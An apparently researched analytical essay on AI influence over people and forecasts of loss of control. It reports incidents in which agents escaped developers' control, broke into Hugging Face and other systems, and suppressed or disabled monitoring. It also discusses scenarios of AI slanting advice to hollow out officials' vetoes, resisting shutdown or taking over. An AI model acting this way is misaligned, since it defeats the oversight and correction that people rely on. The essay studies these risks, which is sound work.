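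His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811–1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Neither group stopped the machines, and he concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. But many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may organise more easily. The Writers Guild of America, for example, went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI.

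People also act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Jedlička compares this with a bank run, in which customers who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, voters could blame AI for America's 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs and turn against it, even if high interest rates caused most of the gap.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that is "global and permanent", but Jedlička expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States, and China's government controls what companies deploy. If one country kept human claims assessors, they could retrain assessors elsewhere. But he thinks European job protection may ease social tensions, and a calmer public might resist delegation to AI less.

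He also draws on reactance, people's tendency to fight for a freedom they feel someone is taking away. Reactance can only limit influence that people notice, and most participants in the shopping experiment did not notice the chatbot's hidden steering. Attachment can also strengthen an AI's influence, as it did when users campaigned to keep GPT-4o.

Jedlička doesn't offer a way to predict when resistance will succeed. He accepts that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time, and that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order for decades. His criticism is a good reason to doubt forecasts that treat people's loss of influence as the default, but a weaker reason to expect people to prevent that loss, since resistance must be strong enough to succeed as well as likely to occur.

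### Slow adoption and institutional control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption and control by institutions to limit AI's influence without any uprising. They revised this position after the summer's incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that known methods of AI control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. AI control means security measures that restrict and monitor an agent, whatever its motives. Kapoor and Narayanan think extra money would do more good in AI control than in alignment, which tries to give AI systems the right motives.

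They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. The first mistake matters most here, because institutions can't limit AI influence with controls they don't use.

Slow adoption also offers less protection inside AI companies than elsewhere. A hospital may take years to approve a new model, but the model's developer can put thousands of copies to work before releasing it. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) stresses that the summer's incidents involved unreleased models. Safety rules that apply only at release would have taken effect too late to prevent them.

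However, Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support another of their claims, that dangerous behaviour will appear gradually and give people time to react. The public learned about the rogue agents while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. The reaction was fierce even though the damage was small. This is good evidence against a takeover without any warning, but weaker evidence that later warnings will be as clear, because more capable agents may hide better. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

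The blogger theahura (2026) disputes the whole approach in *AI is not a normal technology*, arguing that the only remaining disagreement is whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and do it better, and that if it does, people will have no jobs left. Even then, people would have to decide whether to give AI systems authority. Voters don't have to choose the most capable candidate, and a court can require a human judge even if software makes fewer mistakes. These decisions limit AI's influence as long as people can enforce them.

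In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote, Narayanan (2026) said that his framework holds unless there is a sudden break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. Even then, he said, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. *AI 2027* describes such a break, so the two sides disagree partly about whether AI research will speed up as much as the scenario assumes.

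### Competition, speed and captured oversight

Forecasters can answer both criticisms with arguments they already make, the first of which is about competition. If only one haulage company in the earlier example brought back its dispatchers, it would make £7 million a year instead of £10 million. If a law made both companies bring them back, each would still make £10 million. Competition therefore makes it expensive to reverse alone, but it doesn't rule out reversing together. Countries, such as America and China in *AI 2027*, would find it harder to reach an agreement because no government can impose the same law on both.

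Speed is a more serious problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, which relies on institutions having time to adjust. California sued OpenAI 118 days after the company announced the attack on Hugging Face. That is quick for a state government, but the time horizon METR measures for leading models doubles in about the same time. At Agent-4's pace in *AI 2027*, 118 days would bring about 17 years' worth of algorithmic progress. Sahoo adds that institutions under time pressure may come to treat human deliberation as a burden and remove it. People would then lose the chance to contest decisions, as well as the time to do so.

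Some responses are faster than a lawsuit. Hugging Face cut off the attackers within days, and an operator can shut down an agent much faster if someone is watching it. Institutions can also impose delays, such as requiring a company to wait before deploying a new model. Companies lose more by waiting when AI progresses quickly, but a government can still enforce such rules.

AI systems could also influence the people who are supposed to correct them. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* does this by slanting its advice to officials. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes how this could happen without a hostile goal or any competition. Suppose a ministry tells an agent to maximise citizens' welfare. Welfare may fall very little if the agent leaves officials formally in charge but makes their vetoes ineffective. Outsiders would see nothing wrong until an official tried to use a veto.

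Misleading the people who correct AI systems would be harder if those people were independent of each other. An AI adviser that misled one regulator would still have to deal with judges, journalists and rival companies. If they all relied on the same model, however, they might all get the same slanted advice. Kulveit and colleagues also answer Jedlička's point about revolts by arguing that automated police would not refuse to suppress one. But this assumes that governments have already automated their police, which people could also resist.

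### Lawsuits, bills and company rules

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control during tests, but had made only 27 of them public. California wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm.

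If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would come to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting every misled user separately could produce a far larger total. A court order would probably matter more than the penalties, because it could restrict the company's future tests. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

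Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business to freeze development of the most advanced models. In the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits allege that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They also list incidents in which agents entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to Philadelphia's police. Their suit goes much further than California's because it would stop development instead of making it safer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), no court had ruled on the claims by 13 November, and no defendant had filed a response.

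Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to a November article in *Reason* magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, ban systems with certain traits that might lead to it, and pause advanced development. Congress has not passed it. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating the Hugging Face attack. The officials include both Republicans and Democrats, which suggests that the two parties can agree on the need to investigate, though agreeing on a ban would be much harder.

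Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September. *THE Journal* reported that the code would require models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement addresses the fault behind most of the year's incidents. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Training models on the code would not guarantee that they follow it, since models have broken rules they understood. Microsoft could also change the code at any time.

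Companies themselves have made the most concrete changes so far. OpenAI says it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will let outside evaluators see about as much as their own staff can. OpenAI also supports a proposed law, the FRONTIER Act, that would make independent verification mandatory. These promises came after public pressure, which supports Jedlička's view that societies react. They will be stronger evidence of a lasting limit if the companies keep them when doing so is expensive.

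Almost all of this pressure concerns dramatic incidents and possible takeovers. A break-in has a date, a victim and a company to sue, but if an insurer's staff slowly stop questioning its AI agents' decisions, there may be nothing to report and nobody with a clear legal claim. The checks of 2026 are therefore much better evidence against the forecast of a takeover than against the forecast of a gradual gain in influence.

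### Decisions that people took back

Organisations have often withdrawn software from decisions, sometimes within days. In August 2020, after the pandemic had forced England to cancel school exams, the regulator Ofqual used a statistical formula to set final grades. The formula lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had proposed for A-levels, the main exams for university entry. Pupils protested, and the government abandoned the formula four days after publishing the results. It could act quickly because schools had already submitted the teachers' grades, which it used instead. The switch raised the share of top grades to 38%, from about 25% the year before, and left some universities with more successful applicants than places.

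Michigan took much longer to correct an automated system's mistakes. In 2013 the state began using MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud, often without any official checking the case. It stopped the fully automated accusations in 2015, after the system had accused about 40,000 people. A state review of about 22,000 cases found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. Michigan repaid money it had taken and later agreed to a $20 million settlement. Its staff could still assess claims, so the delay came mainly from the state's failure to see or admit the mistakes.

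Companies can also lose a lot of money before they reverse a decision. Zillow, an American property website, launched a business in 2018 that relied on software to price the houses it bought and resold. It closed the business in November 2021 after paying more for many houses than it expected to resell them for. It wrote off more than $500 million and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision earlier and at less cost. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, and the next month it apologised and let the staff keep their jobs.

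These cases show that people can take decisions back from a system after it fails publicly, even if a government or company has defended it. They don't show how often people succeed, because withdrawals attract more attention than systems that stay in place. Most of the software was also far simpler than today's agents. Above all, there were still teachers, benefits officials, estate agents and call-centre staff who could do the work.

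### Why reversal gets harder

Replacing one AI service is usually manageable while other businesses and the courts continue as before. A shop owner who distrusts the agent that orders stock can switch to another agent, or phone the suppliers for a few weeks. Replacement is harder if every shop and supplier has used agents for ten years, and nobody remembers the suppliers' terms or can find out why the agents chose them. The owner can still cancel the subscription, but the shop may run out of stock within days.

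Losing skilled staff can make recovery much slower. Suppose an insurer needs 1,000 claims handlers to manage without AI agents, and each experienced handler can train two newcomers a year. If nobody leaves, the number of trained handlers triples every year. An insurer with 100 handlers left has enough after just over two years, but one with five needs nearly five years. An insurer with none would have to recruit them elsewhere, and its rivals may have none either. These figures are illustrative, but they show why keeping a small group of handlers in practice could be worth much more than their daily work.

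Good records also make an AI system's decisions easier to reverse. England could undo its exam grades because schools had kept an independent judgement for each pupil. A ministry that stored only an AI system's final decisions would have to reassess every case to undo them, including those in which witnesses have died or documents have disappeared. Storing the system's written reasons would help, but less than storing the original evidence, because the reasons may be wrong.

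Technical standards can also take away a choice that people formally still have. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of ad blockers in Google's Chrome browser. Chrome once let blockers inspect and cancel any request a web page made. Under Google's newer rules, they can only give Chrome a limited set of instructions. Volunteers still maintain the lists of what to block, but Chrome can't run them in full. Users can change browsers, so this decision is easier to escape than one built into a tax system. Here, Google and the advertising industry have the influence, but agents could become just as hard to remove if other software worked only with them.

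Even if people keep the skills and records they need to take back authority from an AI system, they may also need the system's cooperation. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares this with the dictators of the Roman Republic, who received emergency powers and were expected to return them. The arrangement worked while a dictator was not far more capable than his peers, belonged to a community that expected him to step down, and would suffer if he refused. Modern governments have often kept emergency powers long after the emergency because the powers were easier to grant than to end. An AI system far more capable than its overseers would weaken all three safeguards, because the overseers could not judge its work and the system might not care about its reputation or fear punishment.

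The comparison is less worrying for systems that people can switch off whether or not the system cooperates. It becomes more relevant if agents can resist shutdown, or if people depend on them too heavily to dare switch them off. A government could test whether it can still do without an AI system by suspending it for a week and having staff do the work. If claims went unpaid or hospitals had to cancel operations, the government would discover its dependence while it could still turn the system back on.

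## How accurate the forecasts have been

Some forecasts about AI are now old enough to check. *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, is the most useful one because it contains so many dates and numbers. Measurable progress has been somewhat slower than the scenario predicted, but much faster than most expert panels expected. These comparisons mainly cover benchmarks, money and computing power, and very few of the forecasts whose dates have passed were about influence over people.

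### How to grade a scenario

A grader lists a forecast's dated claims, decides what would make each one true, compares the predicted dates or values with the real ones, and combines the results. It is best to set the criteria before looking at the outcome, because a vague claim is easy to match to events afterwards. Detail makes a forecast easier to grade but less likely to be right, a trade-off that Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). A forecast that agents will become more useful can hardly fail. *AI 2027* made a more specific prediction, a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The best model reached 74.5%.

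For a claim that comes true early or late, the grader can calculate a pace ratio:

pace = months the scenario allowed ÷ months it actually took

*Checking in on AI-2027* found that the scenario's claims for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and judged progress to be about a month behind. Five months of the scenario had taken six months, which is 83% of the forecast pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen after about 25 months (21 ÷ 0.83), in May 2027. The delay would grow from one month to four.

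If the deadline passes before the predicted value is reached, the grader can instead compare the actual change with the predicted change. The scenario predicted that SWE-bench scores would rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%. They rose 2.5 points, or 19% of the predicted amount.

Extrapolating from a pace ratio assumes that the pace stays the same. That assumption is doubtful for *AI 2027*, whose later events depend on AI speeding up AI research. If the speed-up is weaker than in the scenario, those events will come later than the dates calculated from the ratio.

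### The scenario's first year

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded 15 of the numerical predictions in its scenario *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace and judges most of the descriptive claims to be on schedule. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

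The 65% depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the authors averaged across categories to stop that subject from dominating. A simple average of the 15 would have given 75%, and the median was 84%, so either would have made their scenario look better.

Individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. The 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace predicted by one version of the authors' model, but at only 66% of the pace shown in their original graph, which contained an error.

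Progress was slowest on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's research on AI software, at 17% of the predicted pace. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure was low mostly because they had since lowered their starting estimate, for April 2025. They thought uplift had grown at about the expected rate since then. Lifland added that nobody can observe uplift directly, so their figure is an educated guess.

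In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%. It had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Retiring outdated benchmarks is reasonable, but removing a large miss also raises the average, so the two grades are not directly comparable. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a high priority in mid-2026. The project acknowledged that this major event had apparently not happened.

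### Checks by other people

In April 2026, an independent tracker of 53 predictions from the scenario listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as only beginning to emerge and nine as not yet testable. The predictions that were confirmed, ahead or on track make up 51% of the total, or 87% if the 22 that were only emerging or not yet testable are excluded. Only 26% of all the predictions had been confirmed.

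The tracker's maintainer noticed that events involving security, safety and government tended to come early, while progress in capabilities and computing power came late. The main example was Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. The maintainer judged it about a year early by comparing it with Agent-2, whose hacking skills appear in the scenario in early 2027. But *AI 2027* also describes Agent-1 as a good hacker in late 2025, and by that comparison Mythos Preview was not early. Hacking is also a capability, so the pattern depends partly on which events the grader classifies as security.

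The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed to the original timeline research for the *AI 2027* scenario and predicted the latest date, 2032, for AI that outperforms the best human programmers. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of its forecasters moved that date to 2031 after seeing many parallels between the scenario and the news. The forecaster still found the scenario hard to grade because there was no way to measure how many of its details were right.

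In the scenario, the leading AI company sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch sees the same political logic in the US defence secretary's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop some of its restrictions. A judge later blocked the decision. A stricter grader could call the prediction wrong, since it was about employees inside a company and the real dispute was between a company and the government.

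### Forecast dates that moved both ways

The scenario's forecasters have repeatedly changed their forecasts. They define an automated coder as an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, at which the company would prefer AI alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
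|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Both men had moved their dates later during 2025, partly because progress was slightly slower than they expected. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two main reasons for moving them earlier again in April. METR's time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80% horizon he considered necessary from three years to one. Reaching a horizon a third as long takes about 1.6 fewer doublings, or just over six months less at four months per doubling. About a third of his 18-month revision may therefore have come from lowering the requirement.

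There is also a lot of uncertainty around the medians. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that in August Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. The authors were more confident because three methods of forecasting the date gave similar answers, but they admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that supported their existing views.

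The largest change came less than three months later, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4%. They now put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

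This was a serious error for a three-month-old model, even though events moved in the direction its authors had warned about. AI's effect on research went from the scenario's weakest result in February to one of its strongest in November. Much of that change came from this one METR report, which outsiders can't fully check.

These forecasts will also be harder to grade than the original scenario. Since August, they have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically possible. If governments slow development and the milestones arrive late, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecasts were wrong.

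### Panels and individual forecasters

Expert panels have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022, a tournament asked 169 people, including subject experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events), for forecasts about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

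The panels overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Individual forecasters also did not beat a simple formula that extended existing trends. Combining their forecasts improved accuracy, but not enough to beat the formula.

A newer panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), made a similar mistake. In April and May 2026, its experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3.1 hours.

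In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by several groups, including his own. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Heads of AI companies were the main group to be too optimistic, and the advances they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

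Forecasts of AI's effects on society have been more accurate than forecasts of its capabilities. Most forecasters expected people to do about 4% of their work with AI's help by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd notes that most also correctly expected no large effect on employment or the size of the economy by now. A panel that badly underestimates what AI can do may still predict its social effects fairly well, at least over a year or two.

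Planned Obsolescence (2026) also found its January forecasts for 2026 too cautious. It had given five forecasts a probability of about 80% and another five about 20%, which implied that about five of the ten would come true by the end of the year. By mid-August two clearly had, including one that AI would get a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad. Two more arguably had, though for one of them it was unclear whether AI could write up its mathematics well enough for a top journal. The blog estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than predicted.

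The exceptions are more relevant to influence because they involve negotiating with people and handling changes of plan. It was unclear whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests, and no agent was close to being able to organise a wedding for 100. She also points out that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which made them easier for AI. Her forecasts may therefore have been less cautious about messy work than about mathematics.

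### Who chooses the claims and who grades them

Assessments of past forecasts can reach opposite conclusions depending on which forecasts they include. Todd found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI, but AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one success among five high-profile predictions whose deadlines had passed. The website deliberately collects the most prominent predictions, such as Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Famous predictions tend to be extreme, so they fail more often than the median answer in a survey.

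Graders can also disagree about nearly the same claim. The ledger lists a prediction that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025 as a miss. *AI 2027* said that AI systems would "function more like employees" that year, and its authors rated the passage fairly accurate. Neither phrase specifies how many companies would have to use agents, or for what work.

Most of the grades also come from people judging their own forecasts. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate rises to 57% if each partial hit counts as half. Half of its ten predictions in 2025 were partial hits, so that year's score depends heavily on how generous the graders were. They publish a reason for each verdict, which lets readers dispute it. Many of the misses came true later, which suggests that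 the forecasters were better at predicting what would happen than when.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the following years. The post's writer is a friend of Kokotajlo's and co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, so the praise may be generous. It is a fair impression of a text that anyone can read, but it doesn't score the individual forecasts.

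Professional surveys can also have unclear wording. One LEAP question asked panelists what share of their colleagues would eventually choose each of several scenarios as the closest match to events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented the answers as the scenarios' probabilities, but a scenario chosen by 30% of a panel does not necessarily have a 30% chance of happening. The institute corrected the error after readers objected.

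### Forecasts about influence over people

Only a handful of the forecasts above concern influence over people, or people's response to it:

| Forecast | Due | Grade so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes propaganda much more effective | 2026 | Mostly wrong |
| Personal assistants ask before buying, and few people use them | Mid-2025 | Correct |
| AI often tells people what they want to hear | Late 2025 | Correct, but easy |
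| Extreme unprompted behaviour towards users has stopped | Late 2025 | Doubtful |
| The public cares much more about AI | 2026 | Wrong on the chosen survey |
| People do 4% of their work with AI's help | End of 2025 | Too low |
| Senior officials consult an AI for hours a day | December 2027 | Not yet due |

The propaganda forecast comes from Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, and he has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. Most posts in the Russian and Iranian campaigns described earlier attracted little attention, which supports his assessment. But AI did become very persuasive in conversation, so the forecast was wrong mainly about how easily propagandists would find an audience.

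*AI 2027* correctly predicted that early assistants would struggle to attract users, which was a forecast of limited influence. It deserves less credit for predicting flattery, because models were already prone to it when the scenario came out. Its authors mention a possible counterexample to its claim about extreme behaviour, from July 2025, when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". However, the claim covered only behaviour that users had not encouraged, and users had partly prompted this.

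The AI Futures Project says its biggest error was its forecast of public concern, which did not increase in the survey it had chosen. Its forecasters think AI has become much more prominent and wonder whether they picked the wrong survey. The lawsuits and bills of autumn 2026 suggest they may be right. Still, forecasters can easily raise their own scores by replacing a measure after seeing an unfavorable result.

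Panels have made further predictions about social effects, but most can't be checked for years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts expect 15% of adults to use AI for companionship every day by 2030. In the 2026 survey, 58% of experts thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of the public. About two-thirds of each group thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. These answers are relevant to reliance on AI, but someone who makes better decisions with an assistant may also be less able to decide without it.

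Other surveys are harder to grade. In the subtitle of *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) warn that AI will be "significantly more influential" within ten years, without giving a threshold for testing the forecast. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports broad agreement that AI companies are already gaining power relative to the public sector. This judgement concerns the influence of the people who run those companies, not of AI systems.

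In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks was close to zero, so a good record on benchmarks did not show whose views on takeover to trust. One possible reason, according to Second Thoughts, is that people who expect an explosion in AI progress predict much the same events as people who expect a slower, more complicated path, until AI becomes extremely capable. Lifland replied that careful observers should find some evidence before then.

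AI systems may soon provide another source of forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that their skill at other kinds is still uncertain, including conditional questions such as how likely a takeover would be if companies did not slow down.

The next major forecast to come due is Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considers unlikely to come true. It also criticises the company for imprecise wording and for not predicting any earlier milestones. Even if the prediction comes true, it will only confirm a forecast about capability. The events in *AI 2027* that would test a forecast of influence, such as officials starting to depend on Agent-5, come at the end of 2027, and at 75% of the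 scenario's pace they would not be due until late 2028.

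## How findings should change the probability

The most important forecasts about AI influence can't be checked for years, so any probability assigned to them now must rest on partial evidence. One method splits a forecast into conditions and multiplies their probabilities. Another starts from an overall probability and adjusts it as findings come in. Both methods use simple arithmetic, and most mistakes come from the numbers people put into it.

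### Multiplying the conditions

Suppose somebody puts the four conditions for lasting AI influence at 80% for agents working without people, 60% for their obtaining influence, 40% for its serving ends people reject, and 40% for people failing to stop or reverse it. The numbers are only illustrative. The chance that all four hold is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.077, or 7.7%

Each number has to be the probability of its condition given that the earlier ones hold. The last 40% is the chance that people fail to stop agents that already work alone, have influence and use it badly. Someone who pictured today's agents instead might write 20%, and the result would fall to 3.8%. Small changes to all four numbers can also have a large combined effect. Raising each by ten points gives 15.8%, and lowering each by ten gives 3.2%.

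The calculation is more useful for identifying which evidence matters. If it became certain that agents can work without people, and nothing else changed, the total would rise only from 7.7% to 9.6%. If it instead became certain that their influence would serve bad ends, the total would rise to 19.2%. Much of the progress in 2026 concerns the first condition, which most forecasters already thought likely.

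Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. In 2023 the company Good Judgment put his six premises to a group of superforecasters, and Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

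| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI that plans and understands how power works | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
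| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six multiplied** | **5%** | **0.2%** |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did and the rest much lower ones, so they disagreed with him mainly about whether people would contain the damage. The last premise is partly an ethical question, and a good forecasting record is little help in judging it.

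Carlsmith was unsure of his 5% estimate. Multiplying low and high values for each premise gave a range of about 1% to 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. In a later essay, he explained that 5% had been too low given how he expected to react to such systems. He had assigned only 65% to the first premise, that they would exist, so his numbers implied a risk of about 8% once they did. He expected to be more frightened than that when he faced one.

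### Objections to long chains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone, calls this style of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each stage and put his overall chance at 2%. Once Trump had passed four stages, the same numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

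Yudkowsky blames three habits for making multi-stage estimates too low. People don't raise their probabilities for the later stages enough, although a candidate who has won four stages is evidently stronger than they thought. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also prefer moderate probabilities because 95% sounds overconfident, so adding stages can make almost anything look improbable.

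Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, applied the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* If people write something near 50% for every step, six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. Soares's own numbers for a three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. An outcome tends to look unlikely when it is written as a chain of required steps, and he pointed out that survival can be written that way too. If survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, and these have chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

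Carlsmith replied that some outcomes do require many things to happen. Being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery, is improbable however one sets out the steps. He accepted that his product was a lower bound, but thought other routes would add only a percentage point or two. He also doubted that humanity needs all three of Soares's conditions, since an indifferent research community might still solve an easy problem. His own three-premise version also gave about 5%, although he admitted that he had grown used to thinking in terms of six premises.

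As a rough check, the superforecasters' overall probability that all six premises were true was 1%, five times the product of their answers on the separate premises. Some of that gap comes from combining different people's answers, because multiplying a group's medians does not give the median of its members' products. The rest may be the distortion Yudkowsky describes.

The criticism is a good reason to distrust the probabilities people put into a chain, but multiplying them still gives the right answer if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Anyone who uses the method can also estimate the outcome directly and look for the source of any difference. Missing routes are a real problem for forecasts of AI influence. A chain that describes a takeover leaves out gradual disempowerment, so its result is a minimum for the probability of losing control by any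 route.

### Adjusting a probability to a finding

A finding should change a forecast's probability according to its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the finding is if the forecast is true than if it is false. If a result has a 60% chance of appearing when the forecast is true and a 40% chance when it is false, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means that the finding should change nothing. The rule, which *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) treats as the standard for a rational person, uses odds instead of percentages:

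new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

This section uses a starting probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, as an illustration. That figure is within the range of expert opinion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated existential risk from AI. The median estimate was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 0 to 70%.

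Now apply three findings from earlier sections, again with invented ratios:

| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI out-persuades human experts in text | 1.3 | 12.6% |
| Reported incidents rise | 1.5 | 17.8% |
| More capable agents raise less for charity | 0.8 | 14.8% |

The three ratios multiply to 1.56, so the odds go from 1:9 to 1.56:9, which raises the probability from 10% to 14.8%. If the findings are independent, the order in which they are applied doesn't affect the result. The result does depend heavily on the starting probability. The same evidence would move a sceptic from 1% to 1.6% and a pessimist from 50% to 61%, so findings this weak can't settle a dispute between people who start so far apart.

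### Counting the same growth twice

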